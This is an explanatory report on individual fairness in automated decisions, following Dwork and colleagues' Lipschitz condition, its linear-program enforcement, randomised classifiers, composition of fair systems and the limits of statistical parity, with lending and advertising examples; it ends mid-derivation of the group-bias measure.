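# Fairness through awareness: treating similar individuals similarly, and how far that secures fairness between groups

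## The problem the 2012 proposal set out to solve

Under fairness through awareness, an automated decision system is fair if people who are similar for the task at hand get similar outcomes. If repayment is what matters in lending, for example, two applicants who are equally likely to repay should get much the same terms, whatever their race or sex. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formalized this idea in *Fairness Through Awareness*. This report calls the paper's proposal "the 2012 proposal" because later work cites the version published in 2012, though the manuscript dates from November 2011. Researchers now call its central requirement individual fairness.

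The more familiar way to look for discrimination is to compare groups, for example by asking whether women get loans as often as men. *Introduction to Fairness* (Pitassi and Zemel, 2019), a later lecture by two of the proposal's five authors, presents fairness through awareness as aiming for both similar treatment of similar individuals and equal outcomes for the two groups. It is possible to achieve one aim without the other, and a large part of the theory concerns when this happens.

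### A credit-card advertisement

The 2012 proposal concerns classification, which means assigning each person to one of several outcomes based on data about them. Today the rule for assigning outcomes usually comes from machine learning. In lending, for example, an algorithm finds patterns associated with repayment in the records of past borrowers and applies those patterns to new applicants.

Dwork and colleagues took their motivating case from advertising. In August 2010, The Wall Street Journal's *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only* described a tracking company called x+1. From a single click, x+1 correctly identified one visitor to a website as a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about 50,000 dollars a year, shopped at Wal-Mart and rented children's videos. The company sorted visitors into 66 market segments, including "White Picket Fences", which covered people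 aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over 50,000 dollars. The bank Capital One used these guesses to decide instantly which credit cards to show a first-time visitor. Capital One replied that it only suggested products and that anyone could apply for any card, according to the part of the story reprinted in Fox News' *Online, Advertisers Know All But Your Name* (2015).

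Dwork and colleagues were worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers. A bank can steer visitors without anyone there knowing their race. Their set-up therefore separates a trusted data owner, here x+1, which holds the personal data, from an untrusted vendor, here Capital One, which wants to classify people. They wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever the vendor's motives were, while otherwise leaving the vendor free to pursue the customers it wanted.

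### Why deleting race or sex does not work

A protected group is one against which discrimination is to be prevented, such as a group defined by race or sex. The obvious remedy, deleting the column that records membership, fails because other data carry the same information. This remedy is called fairness through blindness, or through unawareness. Dwork and colleagues call the other data that carry this information redundant encodings.

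A single item, such as a postcode in a segregated city, is sometimes enough to infer a person's group. More often the information is spread across many items. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. You can infer almost nothing about a particular visitor from that correlation alone, but a browsing history contains many like it, and together they can be enough.

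Weak clues to group membership add up quickly. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a feature follows a bell curve in each, with the same spread but averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing someone's group from this feature alone succeeds about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Using the sum of 100 such features, independent within each group, the guess is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right about 98% of the time. Accuracy rises because the gap between the groups' average totals grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random spread of the totals grows only with the square root of that number.

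Nobody has to intend this. If sex helps to predict the outcome and the sex column is gone, an algorithm that searches for accuracy will tend to rebuild it from whatever remains, and the textbook's authors conclude that the resulting classifier is essentially the old one. (They make an exception for small sets of hand-picked features, which may carry little trace of the deleted attribute.)

A recent lending case involved one such feature. Until September 2017, the student lender Earnest scored refinancing applications partly on the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance* of the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It also made an allegation about individuals rather than groups, that two applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes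 got different outcomes because underwriters could override the model at their discretion. Earnest denied the allegations and settled in 2025 for 2.5 million dollars.

A lender that wanted to delete the proxies as well would first have to decide what counts as one. Sharma (2026), writing from the lender Upstart, shows in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that even this is awkward. Suppose the lender flags a feature whenever 95% of the people with some range of its values belong to one group. If the group is half the population, those values must be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. If the group is 3% of the population, they must be about 614 times as common, so the rule would almost never flag a proxy for a small minority. Sharma proposes fixing this ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, and letting the percentage vary. But the test examines features one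 at a time, and the Pinterest problem comes from combinations of features.

Deletion also throws away useful information. In Sharma's example, length of credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes the same point, citing the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, that lenders often have good reason to use the criteria that stand in for group membership.

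There is a further objection, which I think gets less attention than it deserves.

Ignoring group membership can lead to bad decisions even when no other data reveals it. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. A firm that looks for talent among economics students will pick the wrong members of the minority because it ignores which group they come from. The "awareness" in the paper's title means knowing who is similar to whom for the task, and in a case like this that requires knowing each person's group.

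Blindness can still be useful. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) accept that it cannot guarantee fairness, but they found across several datasets that models without the protected attribute had smaller gaps between groups with almost the same accuracy. Their results support leaving the attribute out unless there is a good reason to include it, but not relying on that alone to make a model fair.

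American credit law requires blindness to protected attributes, but how much more it requires is currently in dispute. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, the use of a protected attribute or a proxy for it, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule produces unequal results. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, finalised a rule that drops disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). Two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued over the rule on 29 October, according to the Center's press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

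### Six ways to discriminate

Dwork and colleagues end their paper with a "catalog of evils", an informal list of the behaviour they want to prevent. The version below uses mostly examples from credit.

1. Blatant explicit discrimination: a site checks whether the visitor is a woman and, if so, shows her a worse card.
2. Discrimination by redundant encoding: the site checks for a browsing pattern that nearly all women and hardly any men share.
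3. Redlining: a bank refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods because the people who live there are poor or are people of colour.
4. Cutting off a segment where the group is over-represented: a lender turns away all night-shift workers, 25% of whom belong to a minority that makes up 10% of the population.
5. Self-fulfilling prophecy: a lender picks minority borrowers who are unlikely to repay, then cites their defaults as a reason to stop lending to the minority.
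6. Reverse tokenism: a bank rejects one outstanding majority applicant so that it can point to that person when a minority applicant complains.

The fifth practice can occur without malice. If a company selects carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate, the second group will build up a bad record. According to the textbook, this can happen simply because the company has more data on the first group. A regulator who checked only the selection rates would find nothing wrong. The rates would not reveal reverse tokenism either, because one rejection among thousands hardly changes them.

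Comparing individuals works better here, because the outstanding applicant the bank sacrificed resembles others it accepted. A rule that similar people must have similar chances forbids treating them so differently. Dwork and colleagues present their condition as a defence against every practice in the catalogue, but they concede later in the paper that it can fail to stop some of them when the similarity measure places two groups far apart.

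### Chances, rates and the distance between them

The proposal uses a randomised classifier, a rule that gives each person a probability for every outcome and then draws the outcome at random using those probabilities. A visitor might have a 70% chance of seeing the premium card and a 30% chance of seeing the basic one. Randomness helps because probabilities can change gradually from one person to the next. A rule without randomness must have a cut-off somewhere, and two people with almost the same credit score can fall on opposite sides of it.

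To say how different two people's chances are, Dwork and colleagues use, among other measures, the total variation distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the outcomes $a$, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}|P(a)-Q(a)|$$

If one visitor has chances of 0.7 and 0.3 of two outcomes and another has 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. With two outcomes, the distance always equals the difference in the probability of either one. With three cards, if one visitor's chances are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the other's are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), it is half of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3, or 0.3. The distance ranges from 0, when two people have identical chances, to 1, when they can never get the same outcome.

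The same measure applies to groups once each group's chances are averaged. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires each outcome to be equally frequent in the groups compared. If 30% of men see the premium card, 30% of women must see it too. Under exact parity, knowing a person's outcome doesn't help predict their group. For example, a minority that makes up 10% of visitors also makes up 10% of those who see the premium card. Parity can also hold approximately. If the rates are 30% and 25%, the total variation distance between the groups is 0.05.

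The base rate is the frequency of the predicted event in a group. If 80 of 100 borrowers in one group repay and 60 of 100 in another, the base rates are 0.8 and 0.6. Höltgen and Oliver show that decisions based on accurate predictions can widen such a difference. Suppose a model correctly gives everyone in one group a 55% chance of repaying and everyone in the other a 45% chance, and the bank lends to anyone at 50% or above. The bank then lends to everyone in the first group and no one in the second, so a difference of 10 percentage points in base rates becomes a difference of 100 points in lending rates.

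### Two constraints that are easy to confuse

The 2012 constraint, known as the Lipschitz condition, allows two people's outcome probabilities to differ by no more than the distance between them. That distance comes from a similarity metric, a function that measures how different two people are for a given task. A distance of zero means they should be treated alike. If two visitors are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of seeing the premium card, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

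Five years later, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) proposed changing the data before a model learns from them. The method randomly rewrites people's records, including features such as a credit score and recorded outcomes such as a loan approval, so that the outcome depends less on group membership. Because rewriting someone's record is drastic, a distortion constraint limits how far the method may change each person's record, on average over its random choices. If moving a credit score by one band counts as a distortion of 1 and the limit is 0.5, the method can make that move at most half the time. The constraint can also assign a distortion value high enough to effectively rule out turning a very low score into a very high one.

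The Lipschitz condition compares two people's outcomes, whereas the distortion constraint compares one person's record before and after it is altered. Calmon and colleagues aimed chiefly at reducing disparities between groups, and offered the constraint as a way to respect individual fairness as well. This is reasonable, because if two people's records start out similar and each changes only a little, they will still be similar afterwards. Dwork and colleagues use "distortion" differently, to mean the factor by which an estimated similarity metric misstates the true distances.

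Neither constraint implies the other. A transformation that leaves every record unchanged has no distortion, but if one applicant received a loan in the original data and a near-identical one was refused, that unfairness remains. Calmon and colleagues consider replacing each person's record with a random draw from the whole population. They reject this as clearly objectionable on grounds of individual fairness, because it discards everything known about the person. The Lipschitz condition would allow it, because everyone would face the same probabilities.

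## The Lipschitz condition and the optimisation that enforces it

A bank that gave every visitor the same chance of seeing the premium card would satisfy the Lipschitz condition under any similarity metric, but it would gain nothing from its data. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the condition as a constraint and search all the rules that satisfy it for the one that gives the bank the smallest loss.

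Write $V$ for the set of people and $A$ for the set of outcomes. A randomised classifier $M$ gives each person $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over the outcomes. If $d$ is the similarity metric and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, the condition is that for every pair of people $x$ and $y$

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, here 1, of the change in its input. The distance between two people must be the same in both directions and never negative, and the distance between a person and themselves must be zero. A true metric also obeys the triangle inequality: going from $x$ to $z$ by way of $y$ is never shorter than going directly. The Lipschitz condition makes sense without the triangle inequality, but several results below rely on it.

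### Two ways to compare chances

Total variation distance, the first choice for $D$, never exceeds 1. The condition therefore doesn't limit how differently two people at a distance of 1 or more are treated, so the bank can always accept one and always refuse the other. Whoever sets the metric has to use numbers near 0 for similar people and near 1 for very dissimilar ones. If the same metric were scaled from 0 to 10, the condition would have no effect on most pairs.

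The second choice compares chances by their ratio:

$$D_\infty(P,Q)=\max_{a}\,\log\max\left\{\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}\right\}$$

This measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the chances of any single outcome differ between two people. No outcome can be more than $e^{d(x,y)}$ times as likely for one person as for the other. At a distance of 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at a distance of 3 it is about 20. If one visitor has a 50% chance of seeing the premium card, a visitor 0.1 away must have a chance between 45.2% and 54.8%, while a visitor 3 away can have anything from 2.5% to 97.5%. The restriction weakens as people become less alike but never disappears. Distances have no upper limit, which is why Dwork and colleagues thought this version might be the better choice.

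The total variation and log-ratio versions of the condition differ most for rare outcomes. If one person has a 5% chance of a loan and another has 0.1%, the total variation distance is only 0.049, but the first person's chance is 50 times as large, so the log-ratio distance is 3.9. The log-ratio version therefore helps prevent someone from having almost no chance of an outcome when similar people have a much larger one. Its drawback is that if one person has no chance of some outcome, nobody at a finite distance from them may have any chance of it either.

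For the same metric, the log-ratio version of the condition is stricter than the total variation version. The total variation distance between two distributions is at most $1-e^{-D_\infty}$, where $D_\infty$ is their log-ratio distance, and this is at most $D_\infty$. A rule that satisfies the log-ratio version therefore also satisfies the total variation version.

### The linear program

The vendor's wishes enter through a loss function $L(x,a)$, the cost to the vendor if person $x$ gets outcome $a$. (A profit is a negative loss.) The unknowns are the probabilities themselves. Writing $\mu_x(a)$ for the chance that person $x$ gets outcome $a$, the problem is to minimise the average expected loss

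$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\sum_{a\in A}\mu_x(a)\,L(x,a)$$

subject to $D(\mu_x,\mu_y)\le d(x,y)$ for every pair, with each person's probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The objective has this form. The log-ratio constraint becomes $\mu_x(a)\le e^{d(x,y)}\mu_y(a)$ for each outcome, where $e^{d(x,y)}$ is a constant because the metric is fixed in advance. With total variation and two outcomes, neither person's chance of an outcome may exceed the other's by more than $d(x,y)$, which gives two linear inequalities. With more outcomes, an extra variable replaces each absolute value.

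Algorithms can solve any linear program in time polynomial in its size. This program's size is polynomial in the number of people and outcomes, so the time needed to solve it is too. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same probability of each outcome always satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

A problem of polynomial size can still be large. With 10,000 people and two outcomes, there are only 10,000 unknown probabilities but about 50 million pairs, which produce about 100 million inequalities. Much of the later work enforces the condition in other ways. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still treats the Lipschitz condition as the canonical formulation, and it describes some methods that add a fairness penalty or constraint during training and others that adjust a finished model's predictions. Penalties discourage violations but don't rule them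 out, so methods that use them lose the hard guarantee. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes another relaxation, which applies the condition only within each person's neighbourhood because applying it to all pairs can be too restrictive.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender has three applicants. It expects to gain 3 by approving A and to lose 1 by approving either B or C. The similarity metric puts A and B 0.1 apart, B and C 0.3 apart, and A and C 0.4 apart. Without the constraint, the lender approves only A and expects to gain 3.

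Now impose the Lipschitz condition with total variation distance, and let $p$ be A's chance of approval. B's chance must be at least $p-0.1$ and C's at least $p-0.4$. The lender loses money on both, so it sets their chances at these minimums, which are 0.3 apart, exactly what the metric allows between B and C. As long as $p$ is at least 0.4, the lender's expected earnings are

$$3p-(p-0.1)-(p-0.4)=p+0.5$$

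This is largest at $p=1$, where the lender earns 1.5. (If $p$ is below 0.4, C's chance can be zero, but the lender then earns less than 0.9.)

| | Payoff if approved | Chance without the constraint | Chance under the best fair rule | Chance if all three must have the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Lender earns | | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

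The constraint costs this lender half its profit, and two people it expects to lose money on are each more likely than not to get a loan. Whether that is reasonable depends on the metric. The metric rates A and B as almost the same for this task, but the lender values them very differently, so either the lender is relying on something that shouldn't count or the metric leaves out something that should.

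The choice of $D$ matters too. With the same distances and the log-ratio version, the lender does best by approving all three and earning 1. It could refuse B or C some of the time only if it sometimes refused A too, since a zero chance of refusal for A means a zero chance for everyone. For each percentage point of refusal for A, it could refuse B at most 1.11 points and C at most 1.49 points, so it would lose 3 for every 2.6 it saved. If the distances were five times as large, the lender would earn more by refusing some of the time.

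The program covers only the people in $V$, but a lender keeps meeting new applicants, a problem of extrapolation that Dwork and colleagues noted. For decisions with two outcomes, *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives a simple way to extend a fair rule one person at a time. If a fourth applicant is 0.25 from A and 0.2 from both B and C, the newcomer's chance must be within 0.25 of A's 1, within 0.2 of B's 0.9 and within 0.2 of C's 0.6, which leaves the range from 0.75 to 0.8. The triangle inequality guarantees that the permitted ranges overlap, so the lender never has to change the chances it has already set. The extended rule is fair, though it may no longer be the most profitable.

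### Who runs the program

In the advertising case, the data owner solves the program, using a loss function that the bank supplies or that the two write together. The data owner then draws a category for each visitor from that visitor's distribution and passes only the category to the bank, which decides which card to show. The metric is public and comes from an outside source, such as a regulator.

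Even if a prejudiced bank declares an enormous loss for every woman who sees the premium card, the program can lower a woman's chance of seeing it only by lowering the chance of any man at distance zero from her by the same amount. The condition leaves an honest bank a good deal of freedom. Under a metric based on creditworthiness, one advertiser can aim a product at people with poor credit and another at people with good credit, and both can satisfy the same condition.

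But the bank acts after the data owner has finished, so the guarantee has to survive whatever the bank does with the categories. It does, for both choices of $D$. Suppose the bank turns category $a$ into card $b$ with probability $f(b\mid a)$. A visitor's chance of seeing card $b$ is then

$$\sum_{a}\mu_x(a)\,f(b\mid a)$$

When the bank merges categories, it adds their probabilities. Under the log-ratio version, each probability for one visitor is at most $e^{d(x,y)}$ times the matching probability for the other, so the same limit holds for the sums. Under total variation, merging can cancel differences between the two visitors but cannot increase the distance between their distributions.

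For example, suppose there are three categories, and one visitor's chances of falling into them are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) while another's are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which are 0.3 apart. If the bank offers a fee-free card to 80% of the first category, 50% of the second and 10% of the third, the first visitor has a 57% chance of the offer and the second has a 36% chance, so the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.21.

The argument requires the bank to know nothing about the visitor except the category, which is a demanding assumption for a modern bank. If the bank can also see a postcode or an old account, it can treat two people in the same category differently, and the theorem no longer applies.

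### Why the rule has to be random

If a rule without randomness gives two people different outcomes, the total variation distance between their outcome distributions is 1. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, concludes that if every distance between people is below 1, the only fair deterministic rule treats everyone the same. In the example above, a lender that could not randomise would have to approve all three applicants or none, and would earn at most 1.

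Fixed cut-offs also treat similar people differently when applicants can respond to them. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study applicants who can improve their features through effort. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 700 and applicants find it worthwhile to gain up to 20 points. Someone with 680 makes the effort and gets the loan, while someone with 679 does not try and is refused. The effective cut-off has moved from 700 to 680, and two applicants one point apart now differ in effort as well as outcome. Zuo and Khalili prove that any fixed cut-off within the relevant range has this defect, and they replace it with a random one. If a one-point difference in credit score may change an applicant's chance of approval by at most one percentage point, the lender has to spread the cut-off over at least 100 points. A linear program finds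 the most accurate way to do so.

Randomised decisions introduce another kind of unfairness, because the Lipschitz condition constrains only the chances people have before the draw. If a lender draws separately for two identical applicants, each with a 60% chance of a loan, they will get different results 48% of the time. Economists call this equal treatment ex ante but not ex post. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that society sometimes accepts it, most notably in randomised experiments, which are informative because they treat similar people differently. A patient in a trial may find that easier to accept than a loan applicant who learns that an identical neighbour got the loan.

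Repeat applications also create a practical problem. If the lender makes a new random draw each time, an applicant with a 60% chance of approval who applies three times has about a 94% chance of being approved at least once.

One way to deal with both problems is to use one random draw for everyone. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, consider a rule that picks a single random number between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose chance of approval is at least that number. Each person's chance is the same as before, identical people always get identical results, and repeated applications don't help. B and C in the example would get different results 30% of the time, compared with 42% under separate draws. But the number of approvals then depends on that one draw. If 1,000 applicants each have a 60% chance, separate draws would lead to about 600 approvals, give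 or take 15, while the shared draw would lead to either 1,000 or none.

An earlier method kept the total steady by giving each applicant, in effect, a separate threshold, but Wu and colleagues prove that it can treat nearly identical people differently about half the time. Their own method gives up a little fairness for a steadier total. They also prove that randomness cannot be removed completely. If a lender chooses among a finite number of deterministic rules, it will always treat some pairs of very similar applicants too differently, though only slightly if there are many rules. With 1,000 equally spaced thresholds, the unavoidable excess is about a tenth of a percentage point.

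### The link to differential privacy

The log-ratio version comes from differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The answers include randomness, and adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number chosen in advance.

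Differential privacy is exactly the Lipschitz condition with the log-ratio distance when each "individual" is a whole database and each outcome is an answer. The distance between two databases is $\epsilon$ times the number of records that appear in one but not the other. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, databases that differ in one record give any answer with probabilities within a factor of 1.11 of each other, and databases that differ in ten records stay within a factor of 2.72.

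Dwork and colleagues conclude that their definition of fairness generalises differential privacy, and *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, repeats the result. A differentially private system is individually fair in the sense that it gives similar answers for similar databases. But this doesn't help a loan applicant unless the metric also compares applicants in a way that suits lending.

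Privacy researchers took the same step towards general distances soon afterwards. Metric differential privacy lets the output probabilities for two records differ by at most a factor that depends on any chosen distance between them. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2013. A phone might report a random location near its true one, so that an observer can hardly distinguish two addresses on the same street but can still tell one city from another. The condition is the log-ratio Lipschitz condition with a scaling factor, and one family of methods solves essentially the same linear program as the 2012 paper. Xie and colleagues report that these methods lose the least accuracy but are limited to small sets of possible records. Dwork and colleagues had already borrowed a faster method from privacy research.

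### How much accuracy the condition costs

The faster method is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced for differential privacy in 2007. Here it replaces each person with a random stand-in from the same population. It chooses person $y$ for person $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{-d(x,y)}$, so closer people are more likely to be chosen. The loss is the distance between the person and the stand-in. Later processing preserves the guarantee, so a vendor who saw only the stand-in's record could apply any rule, even a hard cut-off, and similar people would still have similar chances.

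The mechanism needs a small correction. Dwork and colleagues state that it satisfies the log-ratio condition, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, and the total used to scale them varies from person to person. This can double the distance between two people's distributions. Imagine one person at a distance of 1 from a cluster of 100 practically identical people. The lone person is about 7.2 times as likely as a member of the cluster to get the lone person as a stand-in, but the condition allows a factor of only 2.72. The version in the survey by Xie and colleagues uses $e^{-d(x,y)/2}$ instead, which restores the guarantee and leaves the general form of the results below unchanged.

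With the corrected formula and the distances from the lending example, A's stand-in is A with probability 0.36, B with probability 0.34 and C with probability 0.30. This is close to picking one of the three with equal chance, because distances well below 1 count as small in the log-ratio version. If the distances were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

The typical distance to a stand-in depends on how crowded the space is. The chance of any particular stand-in falls exponentially with distance, but the number of people at that distance may grow quickly. Dwork and colleagues measure this growth with the doubling dimension. A ball is everyone within a given distance of some person, and the doubling dimension is the smallest number $k$ such that any ball can be covered by $2^k$ balls of half its radius. On a line, two intervals of half the length cover an interval,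 so $k$ is 1. In a plane, covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, so $k$ is just under 3. A metric that depends on many unrelated features has a higher doubling dimension.

Dwork and colleagues first prove an upper bound on the average distance to a stand-in. If the doubling dimension is bounded and no two people are too close together, this distance stays below a constant, however many people there are. When some people are too close together, the mechanism can run on a thinned-out population, with a small loss of both fairness and accuracy. They describe the constant as growing exponentially with the dimension, but the formula in their proof includes a factorial and so grows slightly faster.

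The second result applies to every rule that satisfies the log-ratio condition, including the linear program's optimal solution. For any $k \geq 2$, some populations have a doubling dimension at most proportional to $k$, and every such rule has an average loss at least proportional to $k$ on them.

The proof is by contradiction. Dwork and colleagues scatter people over a high-dimensional sphere so that a typical person $x$ has at least $4^k/10$ others within distance $k$, all well spread out from each other. If the average loss were small, most of these neighbours would have at least half of their probability close to themselves. Because $x$ is within distance $k$ of each neighbour, the Lipschitz condition would then require $x$ to put at least $e^{-k}/2$ of probability near each one. These regions do not overlap, so the total would be at least $(4/e)^k/20$. This exceeds 1 once $k$ reaches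 8, which is impossible for a total probability, so the average loss cannot be small.

The gap between the linear lower bound and the exponential upper bound is wide, and Dwork and colleagues left open whether the upper bound can be improved. The lower bound is more informative for anyone choosing a metric. It shows that in some populations, though not necessarily all, a large loss is unavoidable when the metric lets people differ in many independent ways. Dwork and colleagues state that many metric spaces in machine learning have a bounded doubling dimension, whereas the spaces of databases in differential privacy do not have a small one.

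### Fair systems that are unfair together

Everything so far concerns one decision made by one system. In online advertising, several advertisers compete for the same space, and Dwork and Ilvento show that the result can be unfair even if each advertiser is fair.

In their main example, one advertiser has a job to fill and another sells household goods. Two people are equally qualified for the job, and one of them has just had a baby. The job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.8. The household-goods advertiser, for whom new parents are valuable customers, bids for the parent with probability 0.7 and for the other person with probability 0.2, which is fair under a metric about shopping. If household goods always win when both advertisers bid, a person sees the job advertisement only when the job advertiser bids and the household-goods advertiser does not. This happens with probability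 $(1-p)p'$, where $p$ is the household-goods advertiser's chance of bidding and $p'$ is the job advertiser's. The result is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, for the parent and 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, for the other person. The distance between the two people is zero under the metric for the job, so their chances should have been equal.

Changing the tie-breaking rule does not solve the problem. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any such rule, and any two tasks whose metrics include some distances strictly between 0 and 1, some individually fair classifiers become unfair when they compete.

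Their remedy is for the platform first to pick one of the two advertisers at random, without looking at the person, and let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both people in the example see the job advertisement with probability 40%. The advertisers need not coordinate or change their classifiers. However, the space is left empty more often, on 25% of the parent's visits instead of 6%, and on 50% of the other person's instead of 16%.

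The example resembles what happens on real platforms. *Into the Unknown* (2026) recounts a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of advertisements for careers in science and engineering. The advertiser intended them to be gender-neutral, but the platform showed them to more men than women because competition made women more expensive to reach. Auctions can add a further distortion. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) observes that when the highest bid always wins, a tiny difference in bids can completely change which advertisement a person sees. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) offers an alternative that starts by giving every advertisement a probability of 1, then reduces the probabilities, mostly those of low bidders, until they add up to 1. Similar bids then produce similar chances of being shown.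 This prevents the auction from adding unfairness, but it can't correct for advertisers who value similar people differently.

Systems that each satisfy the Lipschitz condition for the same task and metric can violate it in combination. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and every college admits the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.2. The students care about getting into at least one college. If both apply to two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 51% and 36%, a gap of 0.15, which mildly violates the condition. With five colleges the gap is 0.16, and with ten it falls to 0.08 because both are likely to succeed. In a similar way, the guarantee of differential privacy weakens steadily as a system answers more questions.

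Fairness is harder to secure when selection happens in stages. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes some of its members. Suppose the company divides the candidates into teams and hires one team at random. It will promote everyone if it has hired one particular team, and nobody otherwise. Every candidate has the same chance of being hired, and everyone on a team gets the same treatment. But only candidates on that particular team can ever be promoted, even if candidates on other teams are equally good. In a more realistic version, the company nearly always puts minority candidates on a team with a stronger majority candidate, who then gets the promotion. It might do this out of malice, or because it wants every minority recruit to have a mentor.

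An auditor who examined the hiring and the promotions separately would find nothing wrong with either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that one has to analyse the whole system, including the people and procedures around the algorithms. The same concern applies to systems built from several language models. In experiments with three such pipelines and two datasets, *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias introduced through a prompt could spread between the models and shift the final decisions in ways that the models' separate behaviour did not explain. The experiments measured gaps between men and women rather than distances between individuals, so they support the general point about combining systems but do not test the Lipschitz condition.

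A practical disadvantage of checking the whole system is that a company would have to settle its promotion policy before hiring anyone. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan look for hiring methods that stay fair under a range of later policies. They apply the idea of similar treatment to the teams as well, so that similar candidates have similar chances of being grouped with each kind of colleague.

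## When similar treatment produces equal outcomes for groups

Dwork and colleagues give three arguments that statistical parity alone is not enough for fairness. But the Lipschitz condition does not refer to groups, so a regulator worried about race or sex might prefer to check parity directly. Dwork and colleagues also ask when the Lipschitz condition produces parity without a separate requirement.

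### Why equal rates are not enough

One argument is that parity constrains how many people a firm selects from each group, but not which ones. The firm that looks for talent among economics students can hire the same share of each group and still miss the minority's best candidates, who studied engineering. Procaccia's Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), contain an extreme case. Two groups each have two qualified and two unqualified members, and a classifier accepts only the qualified members of the first group and only the unqualified members of the second. Parity holds because it accepts half of each group.

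The self-fulfilling prophecy is another way to abuse parity. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that, because auditors check their hiring, interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. In Hardt's slides for a talk on the paper, a university admits the smartest students from one group and random students from the other. Suppose 20% of each group would excel and the university admits 10% of each. All the students admitted from the first group will excel, but only one in five from the second will. The university can later cite these results as a reason to prefer the first group.

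The third argument is that parity for a group does not imply parity for the smaller groups within it. An advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but choose people likely to want the product in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other. Nearly all the customers will then come from the first group. In a more troubling example, the protected group is people with HIV, and a company wants to avoid those who have developed AIDS. If they make up a tenth of the group, the company can refuse all of them and a tenth of the people without HIV. It then refuses the same share of people with and without HIV, but has no customers with AIDS.

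Approximate parity is also a weak test when the outcome is rare, because a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Kun (2015), in *One definition of algorithmic fairness*, tests a deliberately silly rule on US census data, predicting a high salary only for people whose country of origin is India. The rule selects about 0.3% of people, and the rates for men and women differ by about 0.3 percentage points, which looks like near-perfect parity. By comparison, the share of people in the data who have high salaries is 19.6 points lower among women. But because the rule's gap is as large as its overall selection rate, it selects men at least twice as often as women.

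Rare outcomes also undermine the claim by Dwork and colleagues (2012) that, under approximate parity, an outcome reveals almost nothing about a person's group. If 1% of one group and nobody in the other sees an advertisement, the groups' outcome distributions are only 0.01 apart in total variation distance, yet everyone who sees it belongs to the first group.

### The largest gap a fair rule can create

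Call the two groups $S$ and $T$, and write $\mu_S(a)$ for the average chance of outcome $a$ among the members of $S$. Dwork and colleagues define the bias between the groups as the largest gap that any rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition can create:

$$\mathrm{bias}(S,T)=\max_{M}\;\big(\mu_S(0)-\mu_T(0)\big)$$

The maximum runs over all Lipschitz rules with two outcomes, 0 and 1. The formula can use either outcome, because swapping them turns one Lipschitz rule into another.

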